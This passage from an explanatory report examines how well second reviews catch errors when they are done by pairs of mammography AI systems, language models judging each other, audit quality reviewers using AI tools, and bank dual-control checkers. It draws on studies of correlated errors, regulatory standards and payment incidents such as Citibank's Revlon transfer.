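At the stricter threshold, the commercial product missed 130 of the 741 screen-detected cancers and the in-house model missed 135. The value of pairing them depends on how many cancers both missed. The next table shows how three rules would perform if the two systems' errors were independent, and how they would perform if the correlation between those errors (phi) were 0.5. It assumes the same phi for misses and false alarms, and counts every woman without a screen-detected cancer as healthy.

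| What the radiologist reads | Cancers sent to the radiologist or clinic, phi = 0 | Cancers sent to the radiologist or clinic, phi = 0.5 | Examinations to read, phi = 0 | Examinations to read, phi = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case that either product flags | 717 | 663 | 7,690 | 5,920 |
| Only disagreements, with joint flags recalled automatically | 717 | 663 | 7,090 | 3,550 |
| Only joint flags, with disagreements cleared | 500 | 554 | 600 | 2,370 |

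Ordinary double reading of the same examinations takes about 259,000 human readings, so all three rules remove roughly 97% or more of the readings. Reading only the examinations that both products flag saves the most time but finds fewer cancers than either product would alone. Automatically recalling the women whom both products flag saves some reading, but about 2,370 women would go to the clinic before a radiologist had looked at their mammograms, and about three quarters of them would not have cancer.

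A pair should also do better than one product with a lower threshold. If phi is 0.5 and the radiologist reads everything that either product flags, she reads 4.6% of the examinations, which include 89.5% of the cancers. If the commercial product alone flagged 4.6% of the examinations, it would find between 82.5% and 92.4% of the cancers, probably towards the lower end, so the second product might add a few percentage points. If both products missed nearly the same 130 cancers, the service would do better to buy one and lower its threshold.

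### Several products on the same women

*External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues, 2020) was the first independent comparison of commercial products. It tested three products on mammograms from a Swedish programme with double reading, and only one performed about as well as the radiologists. Its developers had trained it on the most images, with the position of each cancer marked in detail. The study did not name the products, but MDedge reports that Lunit later announced that the best one was its own. A pair that included one of the weaker products would have had many errors that the better product did not make.

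A service can also merge the outputs of several AI systems into one score instead of letting each one vote. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* describes a public competition that tried this, with more than 1,100 participants and 310,827 examinations. No single algorithm outperformed American radiologists, but combining the best algorithms with one radiologist's opinion improved accuracy.

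More recent products are better, and they perform almost equally on cancers that are easy to detect. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* compares its results with those of a second commercial product on a nearly identical set of Norwegian examinations. When each product flagged the 10% of examinations with the highest scores, one found 93% of screen-detected cancers and the other 92%. They found 38% and 45% of interval cancers. These totals don't show how many interval cancers both products flagged, so a pair could find anywhere from 45% to 83% of them. The pair would find 45% if the better product flagged every interval cancer that the weaker one did, and 83% if the two products flagged none of the same ones.

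*Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) counted the overlap directly. The study ran the same commercial and in-house models on mammograms from 281 women who had attended two screens without a diagnosis before a later screen found their cancer. A model was counted as flagging a woman if it scored her in the highest 10% at both earlier screens, about four years and two years before her diagnosis.

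The commercial product flagged 43 of the women and the in-house model flagged 47. Both flagged the same 29. If their flags had been independent, both would have flagged about seven of the same women. The phi coefficient between their flags is 0.58, close to the 0.56 for two Danish radiologists and the 0.50 for a Danish radiologist and an AI.

Those three figures come from different women and different definitions of a miss, so they cannot be used to determine which kind of pair has the most independent errors. The Norwegian women are an especially hard group because radiologists had not found any of these cancers at the earlier screens. Two radiologists looked back at the images from four years before diagnosis and, for 44 of the 61 cancers that at least one model had flagged, found no feature where the tumour later appeared. Of the 238 women the commercial product had not flagged, the in-house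 model flagged only 18, or 8%. Many of the other 220 probably had no detectable sign of cancer on their mammograms.

The two systems seemed to differ in the kinds of cancer they flagged early. Four of the 14 cancers that only the commercial product flagged appeared at diagnosis as calcium deposits alone, compared with none of the 18 that only the in-house model flagged. Eight of those 18 appeared as a mass with spiky edges, compared with three of the 14. A screening service might use such differences to choose which two systems to pair, but it would need data on far more than 32 cancers to be confident that they are real.

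### Why different brands can fail together

Two AI systems can make the same errors even if different companies built them separately. The simplest reason is that some cancers are invisible on a mammogram, and choosing different products can't fix that.

The labels on training images are another possible cause. Suppose a developer labels a woman's images as healthy because her radiologists cleared her and no cancer was found soon afterwards. If the radiologists missed a cancer, the AI learns from her images as an example of a healthy breast. Two companies that do this in different countries may train their products to make some of the same mistakes, which radiologists would also make. Following the women for longer before labelling their images would reduce the problem.

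The products' training images may overlap. One specialist interviewed by RSNA called publicly accessible image collections vital because they provide diversity. These collections probably make each product more reliable, but if every company trains on the same ones, the products will also become more alike. Similar designs may have the same effect, since current products mostly use related kinds of neural network. In the Norwegian comparison, the developers of the in-house model used no mammograms from the county where the tests took place, yet its flags overlapped heavily with the commercial product's. This suggests that shared images cannot fully explain the overlap in flags.

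Products can also lack the same information. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists reviewed 120 examinations that both Norwegian models had scored among the highest 5%, although the women had no cancer diagnosis in the following six years. Calcium deposits alone explained 72% of the commercial product's marks and 68% of the in-house model's. The radiologists rated 93% of the examinations normal in the half where they had earlier images for comparison, but only 58% in the half where they did not.

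The radiologists knew that none of these women had cancer, so both percentages are probably higher than they would be in a clinic. The gap still matters because neither AI could compare the mammograms with earlier ones. A second AI with the same limitation cannot correct the resulting false alarms, but a radiologist with the earlier mammograms often can. This is a good reason not to recall women automatically when two AI products agree.

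The published studies also provide less independent evidence about different brands than their number suggests. Six studies in Zeng and colleagues' review reported an AI's sensitivity and specificity, and five of them tested versions of Transpara. A service that wants to pair two products would have to run both on its own past mammograms and count the known cancers that both miss.

### Shared errors among language models

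Researchers can test for shared errors on a much larger scale with language models, the AI systems that read and write text. They can ask hundreds of models the same questions and compare the answers. The results matter when one agent, a language model that carries out tasks using software tools, reviews another agent's work.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The paper used two public sets of results. Helm had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and a set from the Hugging Face website had 349 models answering 12,032 questions.

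When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate.

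This measure differs from phi. Phi shows how often two reviewers are wrong about the same case, and Kim and colleagues' measure shows how often they are then wrong in the same way. Both matter if an organisation accepts any answer on which two models agree:

P(unnoticed error) = P(both wrong) × P(same wrong answer, if both wrong)

Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong and phi is 0.5, so that both are wrong on 12%. If they then choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, they agree on a wrong answer for 7.2% of all questions. If they chose at random among three wrong options, the figure would be 4%. But many reviews are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a payment that another agent has prepared. Two models that are both wrong on such a decision always give the same answer, so all 12% would go unnoticed.

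Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models were most alike. On Hugging Face, models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same architecture (the general design of the network) about 8 points more often. On Helm, the same-company effect was only about 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The Helm analysis implies that two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would agree on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. Picking a different supplier would therefore achieve little if both suppliers sell very accurate models.

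Mistakes in the tests' answer keys may explain part of the accuracy effect. If a key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing an error. This would affect the best models most, because they make few other errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with another measure, CAPA. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but defines chance agreement as the agreement the two models would reach at their levels of accuracy if their errors were independent. It calculates observed agreement from the probabilities each model gives to the answers. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, a simple count would record a disagreement, although the probabilities are almost identical. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. If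 the probabilities are ignored, it equals phi for two equally accurate models on yes-or-no questions.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores. The models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are more accurate. If the trend has continued, current models' errors will be more alike than those of the models studied.

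Greater accuracy can still be worth the loss of independence. If two models each get 5% of questions wrong and always give the same wrong answers, the second model adds nothing, and 5% of questions end with an unnoticed error. That is still better than the 7.2% for the less accurate pair. An organisation might therefore be right to use the more accurate models, but it should not count them as two reviewers.

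### When one model judges another's answers

Reviewers usually decide whether to accept an answer instead of answering the question themselves. Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine models judge 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the marks and CAPA, the measure of that similarity. Some of this correlation reflects real quality, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge.

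In one example, a large Qwen model judged that a smaller Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

Kim and colleagues similarly found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. It also marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong. A more accurate model may therefore look worse than it is when a weaker one reviews its work.

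Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would have received no interviews, but about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom every employer was right to reject, so not all of the gap is error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected could not rely on the other 19 employers to correct the mistake.

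### How closely the two models are related

Using the same model as both reviewers gives the weakest check. A second run can reveal errors that vary between runs, but it has the same gaps in knowledge as the first. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that a single model's outputs, such as computer code, varied too little, and that different prompts or more random settings did not solve the problem. The study measured variety rather than missed errors, but a second run that resembles the first is unlikely to catch many errors that the first missed.

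Two products that seem like separate reviewers can make the same mistakes if they are built on one base model. On Helm, two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Only one could process images, but its developers had built it on a text-only model closely related to the other. An organisation that used these two models as its reviewers would almost never catch a shared error by comparing their answers.

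Buyers may not know that two products are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An organisation that accepted every answer this pair agreed on would have accepted a wrong answer to more than one question in five. Different company names are therefore poor evidence of different base models, so the organisation should ask both suppliers and also test the products.

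Pairing systems with different base models offers the best chance of catching errors, though the averages of 42% and 60% include many such pairs and are still well above the random rates. Sharing an architecture is a weaker link than sharing a base model, because two companies can train the same design on different data. This may explain why the architecture effect on Hugging Face was only 8 points, while the two Llama models were nearly identical.

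A less accurate model with different strengths may be the better partner. Goel and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. The strong models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from 75.1%, with the largest gains on tasks where the two models had initially differed most. Part of the gain came on questions that the weak model could answer and the strong one could not, even after training on the correct answers. Learning from a model is different from being reviewed by it, but the experiments show that a weaker model can correctly answer some questions that a stronger one can't.

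### What separate prompts, tools and information can change

Organisations often give two agents on the same base model different instructions, such as telling one to prepare a report and the other to check it for mistakes. This can help when the first agent missed a point, because the instructions direct the second agent to it. Different instructions can't supply a fact that the base model never learned or correct a rule that it learned wrongly. For example, both agents would misread the same contract clause, and the second might confidently defend the first's reading.

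Tools can do more to prevent shared errors, because some of them replace the model's judgment. If the reviewing agent uses a calculator to add up an invoice, an error in the base model's arithmetic no longer matters. If it runs a program instead of reading the code, it can see whether the program fails. The agent still relies on the base model to choose the right test and interpret the result. Two agents that use the same faulty database will also make the same mistake, even if they run on different models.

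Giving the second agent separate information helps when the first agent's error could not have affected that information. A second agent that opens the original invoice can find a wrong amount in the first agent's summary, which it couldn't do from the summary alone. Hiding the first agent's conclusion until the second has reached its own prevents copying, as blinded reading does for radiologists. It doesn't prevent errors that come from a shared base model, because two copies of a model can reach the same wrong conclusion without seeing each other's work.

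An organisation can test a pair of AI agents before relying on it. It can run both agents on past cases with known answers, including some with deliberate errors, using the prompts, tools and documents they would have in practice. The number of errors that both agents miss shows how much the second one adds. If changing only the prompts doesn't change that number, the organisation needs a different base model, better sources of information or a person.

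## AI and the second review in financial audit

Engagement quality reviewers increasingly judge audits that teams carried out partly with AI. They see the team's conclusions but read only part of its file, so they may be unable to notice what the AI missed.

### From planning to the audit report

The manufacturer in the earlier example values its unsold stock at £40 million. While planning the audit, the team sets materiality, which is how large an error must be to matter to somebody relying on the accounts. It also lists the significant risks, which are possible serious errors that need special attention. The stock figure is one, because some goods may be too old to sell at full price. The audit firm appoints an engagement quality reviewer, who may look at these planning decisions before testing starts.

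The team then counts the stock, checks recent selling prices and records its tests and conclusions in the audit file. The reviewer reads the accounts, the draft report and some of the file, and questions the partner in charge. If she doubts the £40 million, the team may have to gather more evidence.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its *AS 1220* requires a review of every audit under PCAOB standards. Many other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose *International Standard on Quality Management 2* (ISQM 2) covers these reviews. In the European Union, Article 8 of Regulation 537/2014 sets the rule for listed companies, banks and insurers.

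| | AS 1220 | ISQM 2 | EU regulation, Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may review | A partner or equivalent, or an individual from outside the firm | A partner, another individual in the firm, or an outside individual | A statutory auditor who took no part in the audit |
| Main question | Does the reviewer know of a significant deficiency? | Are the team's main judgments and conclusions appropriate? | Could the auditor reasonably have reached the draft opinion? |
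| What the reviewer reads | Papers on the main judgments and risks | Selected papers on the main judgments | Papers that the reviewer selects from the file |
| If the reviewer objects | The firm may not let the client use the report | The partner in charge may not date the report | The firm follows its own procedure for disagreements |

Under AS 1220, the reviewer must know enough to lead the audit. Both AS 1220 and ISQM 2 generally require a partner who led the audit to wait two years before reviewing it. The IAASB explains that the main judgments often stay the same from year to year, so a former leader would be judging her own reasoning. It also warns that a reviewer has less authority if the partner leading the audit decides the reviewer's pay.

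Under AS 1220, the reviewer may not approve the report if she knows of any of four significant deficiencies: the team gathered too little evidence, the team reached the wrong overall conclusion, the report is unsuitable, or the firm has ties to its client that compromise the audit. Under ISQM 2, a reviewer with unresolved concerns tells a responsible person at the firm that she cannot complete the review. Article 8 of the EU regulation requires a review before the firm issues its report but lets the firm decide how to settle disagreements, so it does not by itself give the reviewer a veto.

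### How the review differs from double reading

A second mammogram reader examines all of a woman's images and makes a separate assessment, in some services without seeing the first reader's. An audit reviewer starts from the team's conclusions, and ISQM 2 does not require her to gather any evidence. Under the EU test, she could find the team's opinion reasonable even if she would have reached a different one.

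She also reads only part of the file. The share of the team's errors that she catches is therefore:

share caught = share visible in what she examines × share of those that she recognises

If 60% of the audit team's serious errors are visible in the papers the second reviewer reads, and she recognises half of those, she catches 30% of the serious errors. Even with perfect judgment, she could catch at most 60%. A blinded second audit could avoid this limit, but another team would have to repeat months of work.

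AS 1220 requires the reviewer to evaluate the team's response to any significant risk she identifies during the review, even if the team did not list it. Under ISQM 2, she may notice that the team did not make a judgment it should have made, and her questions may lead to more testing. But she usually has to infer such problems from the team's account of its work.

In auditing, "independent" means having no financial interest or relationship that would compromise the audit. Two auditors can meet that requirement and still make the same mistakes, because they trained at the same firm, follow the same manual and use the same software. The two-year wait addresses one source of shared errors, a reviewer's attachment to her own past decisions. But a colleague who has never seen the client may still reason the same way the team did.

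### How often reviewers miss the team's errors

The best available figures come from American inspections, in which the regulator's staff re-examine parts of selected audits. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) reports that the share of inspected firms with at least one formal criticism of these reviews rose from 37% in 2020 to 42% in 2022. In 82% of the criticisms from 2021 and 2022, reviewers had missed deficiencies that inspectors later found. Much smaller shares concerned unqualified reviewers, poor records, missing approvals or audits with no review.

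The rise was steepest among the American members of the large global networks, at 33 percentage points in a year. There are only six such firms, so the increase was two firms.

The percentages count firms and criticisms rather than audits, and the inspectors do not choose a representative sample, so the figures do not show that reviewers miss 82% of errors or that 42% of reviews fail. The figures also include only what the reviewer missed. If a reviewer made the team correct a mistake before the report came out, the inspectors would have no deficiency to find. A screening programme's figures would have the same gap if they included the cancers that both readers missed but not those that only the second reader caught.

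A deficiency in an audit is not necessarily an error in the accounts, because the team may have done too little testing on a figure that was correct. Some wrong figures, unlike most missed cancers, are never discovered. So nobody can calculate phi, the correlation between the team's errors and the reviewer's, from the inspection data.

Firms could supply some of the missing data by counting how often a reviewer's formal notice of concerns led to a correction, since ISQM 2 requires the review's records to include any such notice. The count would omit problems that the reviewer settled informally with the team, and these may be most of the problems.

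The PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review*, a staff study of what changed after AS 1220 took effect, found that reviewers became involved earlier in audits. It also found some evidence that audits improved, but the staff caution that their study cannot show that the standard caused the improvement.

Enforcement cases show in more detail how the check can fail. In one case from June 2023, a reviewer approved several reports without properly evaluating how the teams had handled fraud risks from unusual transactions. In another, from December 2022, the reviewer had done some of the testing himself on two audits, so he was partly reviewing his own work. In a third case, a firm had not made sure that its partners had enough time for their reviews. AI could help with the lack of time, but saving time also makes it easier to approve work without reading it.

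### What AI tools do in an audit

Auditors have traditionally tested a sample of a company's transactions, but software can examine every accounting entry, or journal, in the ledger. *AI in audit* (2025), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), works through a hypothetical example in which a firm builds a tool to look for fraudulent entries at a listed retailer.

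The firm considers two designs. A statistical model could compare each entry with the rest of the ledger and pick out the unusual ones. A neural network could learn the company's normal patterns from current and past entries, then flag departures from them. With either design, the tool shows which features made an entry stand out, such as its amount or posting time, so the team knows what to investigate.

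The firm combines the model with older pass-or-fail checks, gives each check a weight, and sets a score above which the team must investigate an entry. The team may never look individually at entries that score lower.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists other current and potential uses of AI in audit, including matching invoices and other documents to sampled transactions, checking arithmetic, translating documents, summarising minutes and classifying contracts. Some AI agents can perform certain audit procedures. Other tools draft workpapers, the written records of the team's tests, or check finished workpapers for omissions and inconsistencies.

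Software that checks the whole audit file could directly help the second reviewer, who reads only a selection of the papers. It might detect that a conclusion in one paper contradicts a test result in another. This would raise the share of errors visible to her in the formula above. It would not help with a mistake that the team had recorded consistently throughout the file.

AI summaries could have the opposite effect. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a tool that finds and summarises the parts of contracts that contain leases. An auditor might mistake its output for a summary of the whole contract. A reviewer who used such a summary to decide which papers to read could miss the clause that mattered, however skilled she was.

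### A revenue entry that the tool scores as normal

The FRC's imaginary firm recognises that its fraud model may miss transactions that someone consistently posts to the wrong kind of account, because the model looks for entries that differ from the rest.

Suppose a finance manager at a wholesaler invents £3 million of revenue over a year by posting ten entries of £25,000 every month. A normal credit sale increases revenue and the amount customers owe. His entries instead increase revenue and a miscellaneous assets account, so no colleague chases a customer for the money. The audit team has set materiality at £1 million, so the invented revenue is large enough to make the accounts misleading.

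The audit tool scores each entry from 0 to 100, and the team investigates any score above 80. The manager's 120 entries have the same description, amount and accounts every month, so the tool treats them as a normal pattern and scores them at about 15. The team investigates 150 other entries, finds a good explanation for each, and concludes there is no sign of fraud.

The reviewer then opens the file and approves the report. The firm has approved the tool, the ledger data is complete, and the team has explained every flagged entry. If she ran the tool again on the same data, the 120 entries would get the same low scores.

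The second reviewer could still catch a mistake in the team's own work, such as a weak explanation for one of the 150 flagged entries. But if she relies on the tool's list, she cannot catch a fraudulent entry missing from it. If the tool misses 20 of every 100 fraudulent entries, she will miss all 20 too. A reviewer using another method that found half of those 20 would miss only 10.

She could do better without a second AI by asking the team to list the accounts on the other side of every revenue entry, which would show £3 million going to miscellaneous assets. The team could also compare recorded sales with customer payments in the bank records, which are especially useful because the manager cannot change them by choosing different accounts.

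For this reason, the FRC's imaginary firm adds a check for unusual pairs of accounts to its tool. The check would probably catch the wholesaler's fraud, but the reviewer would still miss whatever the improved tool misses.

False alarms can also lead auditors to errors that a tool has missed. In the FRC's example, the tool flags some entries because their amounts are unusual for their description and time of posting. The team finds that the amounts are correct, so it checks the entries with the same description that the tool did not flag. Those entries record genuine transactions but have the wrong description. A reviewer can ask whether the team checked unflagged entries in this way, even if she has never used the tool.

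### Evidence on AI and audit quality

Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used more than 310,000 résumés to estimate how many AI specialists worked at the 36 largest American audit firms. They compared changes in AI hiring with restatements, corrections to accounts a company has already published. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's recent AI investment was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement and 0.9% lower audit fees. The number of accounting employees was 3.6% lower after three years and 7.1% lower after four.

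The fall in restatements was linked to auditors' investment in AI, not their clients', which makes it more likely that the auditors' tools helped. This is still weaker evidence than a trial, because hiring AI specialists is only a rough measure of how much auditors use AI, and a firm that hires them may also be improving its audits in other ways. Restatements also happen only when somebody discovers an error. If AI tools left errors in the accounts that nobody found later, those audits would count as good ones in the study.

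The results concern whole audits, so they do not show whether the second review still adds anything. In the study's interviews, 17 partners from the eight largest American firms described AI as something their firms develop centrally. A central tool can be better than anything one office could build, but the audit team and a reviewer from the same firm will usually have the same one. If that tool consistently misses one kind of error, the firm may miss it at hundreds of clients.

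Auditors can also trust AI too little. In an experiment by Commerford and colleagues (2022), auditors received evidence that contradicted a company's complex estimate. Those who received it from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who received it from a human specialist. Some of the radiologists in London and Strasbourg made a similar mistake.

An audit reviewer sees the team's work, so she is well placed to notice when the team has wrongly dismissed an AI's flag. If the AI valued the manufacturer's stock at £31 million and the team accepted £40 million anyway, the file should contain both figures and the team's reasons. The reviewer can then ask why the team rejected the lower figure. Seeing the team's work helps her much less when the AI wrongly finds nothing unusual, because the file may contain no disagreement for her to ask about.

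### Language models that check each other's work

Some audit tools use language models both to write a conclusion and to criticise it. The FRC explains that the writer and the critic are often the same model with different instructions, and that small errors can grow as one part of a system processes another's output. The critic may still help remove careless mistakes but, like Goel and colleagues' AI judges, is likely to miss errors it shares with the writer.

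One of the FRC's examples applies the same reasoning to a company's controls for preventing errors. An auditor asks an AI to assess each control separately and then combine the results, but does not ask it to look for weaknesses the controls share. The AI may then overrate the controls as a whole. For instance, if two managers must approve a payment and both rely on the same faulty supplier list, each approval could look sound when assessed alone.

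Checking a language model's output against the source documents gives better protection. Under the FRC's 2025 guidance, an audit team may need to document less about the model if it checks all of the output against the cited sources. This catches invented or distorted facts, but it catches omissions only if someone also looks for relevant sources that the model left out.

### What regulators expect

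The FRC has published the most detailed guidance on AI of the three bodies discussed here. In the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), it describes its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI as the first from any audit regulator in the world. The guidance groups the risks to audit quality into three categories:

- The tool may produce a faulty output.
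- An auditor may misunderstand or misuse a good output.
- The firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when the tool works and the auditor uses it as intended.

The third risk matters because auditing standards require enough suitable evidence, and the FRC acknowledges that an AI's output can be hard to compare with more traditional evidence. Firms can reduce all three risks through better design, testing before use, staff training and human oversight. The FRC leaves the balance between these measures to professional judgment and still holds the firm and the partner in charge fully responsible.

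The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) also looked at how the six largest firms in the UK (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) check their tools. Most had well-established procedures for approving a tool before auditors used it, but none formally monitored how its tools affected audit quality. Firms that monitored their tools mostly counted how many teams used them, often to manage software licences.

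The firms supplied this evidence in 2024 and were already planning improvements, so some may measure more by now. But at the time, they were using these tools on real audits without a formal way to tell whether audits were getting better. A screening service would have a similar problem if it knew only how many radiologists had switched on its AI.

Only two of the six firms listed a tool's limitations in its approval documents, although others included them in training or guidance. A reviewer who doesn't know that a tool overlooks consistently misposted entries is unlikely to ask for a test that would find them. The firms also acknowledged that their existing approval procedures might not cover risks specific to AI, and planned to change those procedures.

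The American and international rules for these reviews are more general. Neither AS 1220 nor the requirements of ISQM 2 mention AI. A reviewer must evaluate a judgment in the same way whether or not the team used AI to reach it. A companion international standard, ISQM 1, requires firms to obtain, maintain and use suitable technology, and the FRC applies its British version to AI tools. General rules do not go out of date with each new product, but they give a reviewer little help in deciding what to ask about a particular tool.

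### Whether software can be the reviewer

None of the three review standards lets software be the engagement quality reviewer. AS 1220 requires a partner, someone in an equivalent position, or an individual from outside the firm. Amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 leave that requirement unchanged. ISQM 2 also requires an individual, and the EU regulation requires a statutory auditor, a person whom the authorities have approved to carry out audits.

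The reviewer may have assistants, but the rules for assistants in AS 1220 and ISQM 2 are written for people and include requirements for integrity and objectivity. Software therefore fits better as a tool than as an assistant. Neither standard prohibits such tools, and the reviewer remains responsible for the review.

A firm could therefore have an AI read the whole file, list the weak points and draft the reviewer's questions, as long as a qualified person carried out the review. But a person who signed after reading only the AI's list might not meet AS 1220, which allows approval only after a review with "due professional care". The regulator has taken action against a reviewer who approved reports without such care.

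## AI and dual control in banking

A payment usually has a right answer, unlike many audit judgments. If an invoice is for £80,000 and the screen shows £800,000, anyone who compares the two can see the mistake. Citibank has still released some enormous wrong payments after two or three people approved them, although two careful people should let very few errors through.

### How a payment passes through two people

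Under a typical four-eyes procedure, the £80,000 transfer to a supplier goes through four steps:

1. One employee, the maker, enters the payee, account number and amount from the invoice. The system holds the payment as pending.
2. A different employee, the checker, opens the invoice and compares it with the entry. She also compares the account number with the bank's own record of the supplier.
3. The checker releases the payment. The system refuses if the same login created it.
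4. Somebody else later reconciles the accounts, comparing the money that moved with the payments the bank meant to make.

Reconciliation can reveal an error that both employees missed, but only after the money has gone.

The checker normally sees the maker's entry, so she may read the figure she expects. A stricter system hides the amount, requires her to type it in from the invoice, and holds the payment if the two entries differ. This resembles blinded reading in mammography. It catches typing errors, but a forged invoice would still fool both employees.

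The procedure depends on access rights. *Operational risk* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body of bank supervisors, warns that people with conflicting duties may be able to conceal losses and errors unless the bank has dual controls or other safeguards. A maker should therefore be unable to release payments, and neither employee should be able to change the supplier's account number alone. The administrator who grants these rights should not be able to make payments, since he could give himself a second login and act as both employees.

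The guidelines also list a rule that staff take at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties. A colleague then does the work and may notice a fraud that needed daily attention to stay hidden.

### The Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also wired them about $894 million of its own money, the full amount Revlon still owed, according to Midpage's *In re Citibank* (2022), a summary of the appeal decision. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) notes that most of the debt was not due for another three years.

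The bank's software, Flexcube, could not easily handle the transaction, so staff had to enter it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account to keep it from leaving the bank. According to the trial court's 2021 ruling, staff needed to complete three fields on the screen for the internal account, but the maker completed only one. He believed that one was enough, as did the checker and the senior manager who gave the final approval.

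The three people who approved the Revlon payment had the same wrong belief about the screen, so three approvals gave no more protection against this error than one. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day, and some lenders returned about $385 million. The trial court let the others keep roughly $500 million, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 2022.

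### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which relays a Financial Times investigation, a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee caught it an hour and a half after the payment was processed. The bank reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left Citi.

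The employee had entered the payment by hand in a rarely used system, because of concerns about sanctions. One field came prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee should have deleted, according to the Financial Times account in The Daily Hodl's *Third-Largest US Bank Adds $81,000,000,000,000 To Customer’s Account Balance* (2025). Anyone who compared the screen with an instruction to pay $280 could hardly have missed the difference. The second official probably trusted the first employee's entry, or checked other details and assumed the amount was right.

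Fortune (2025) reports that the third employee caught the error by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. The balances showed the effect of the payment, whereas the third approver in the Revlon case had reviewed the same instruction as the first two.

A simple automatic limit would also have helped, since $81 trillion is many times the assets of any bank. Citi told the press that the transaction was so large it would not have gone through anyway (Shibu, 2025, *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*). That may well be true, but a wrong payment of $28,000 would have passed any such limit. *Bank error in your favor* (Lang, 2025) reports that Citi had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in a year. These cases show how dual control fails, but we can't tell how often it fails because nobody outside the bank knows how many errors its checkers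 stopped.

### Does a second person reduce errors?

The closest evidence for this kind of check comes from hospitals, where nurses often work in pairs to compare a medicine with the prescription. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. The nurses nearly always did the double checks their hospitals required, but rarely independently. The second nurse usually knew in advance what answer to expect. These "primed" checks were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing errors or their severity, even though double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes.

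A checker who sees a completed payment on the screen is in much the same position as the second nurse. But the nurses were not randomly assigned to one kind of check, and they may have taken more care with the riskier medicines. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies, three of them randomised.

A second person seems to help more in lending. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank. Loan officers, whose pay depended on how much they lent, could approve safer applications alone. Riskier ones went to a risk manager on a fixed salary, who read the documents but never spoke to the borrower. In May 2009 the bank began sending more applications to risk managers, which let Berg compare similar loans with and without the second review.

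The second review cut defaults by more than half. After the change, for example, one group of loans got no second review, and 4.36% of them defaulted within two years. Risk managers reviewed the group with the next worse credit rating, and only 2.54% of those loans defaulted.

Risk managers turned down about 20% of the applications they saw. If 5 of every 100 applicants would have defaulted, halving the default rate from 5% to 2.5% would leave 2 defaults among the 80 approved loans. The risk managers would therefore have rejected 3 of the 5 bad loans, along with 17 good ones. This assumes that loan officers sent them the same applications they would otherwise have approved. Their review would be a useful second opinion, but it would produce many false alarms, which are not included in default rates.

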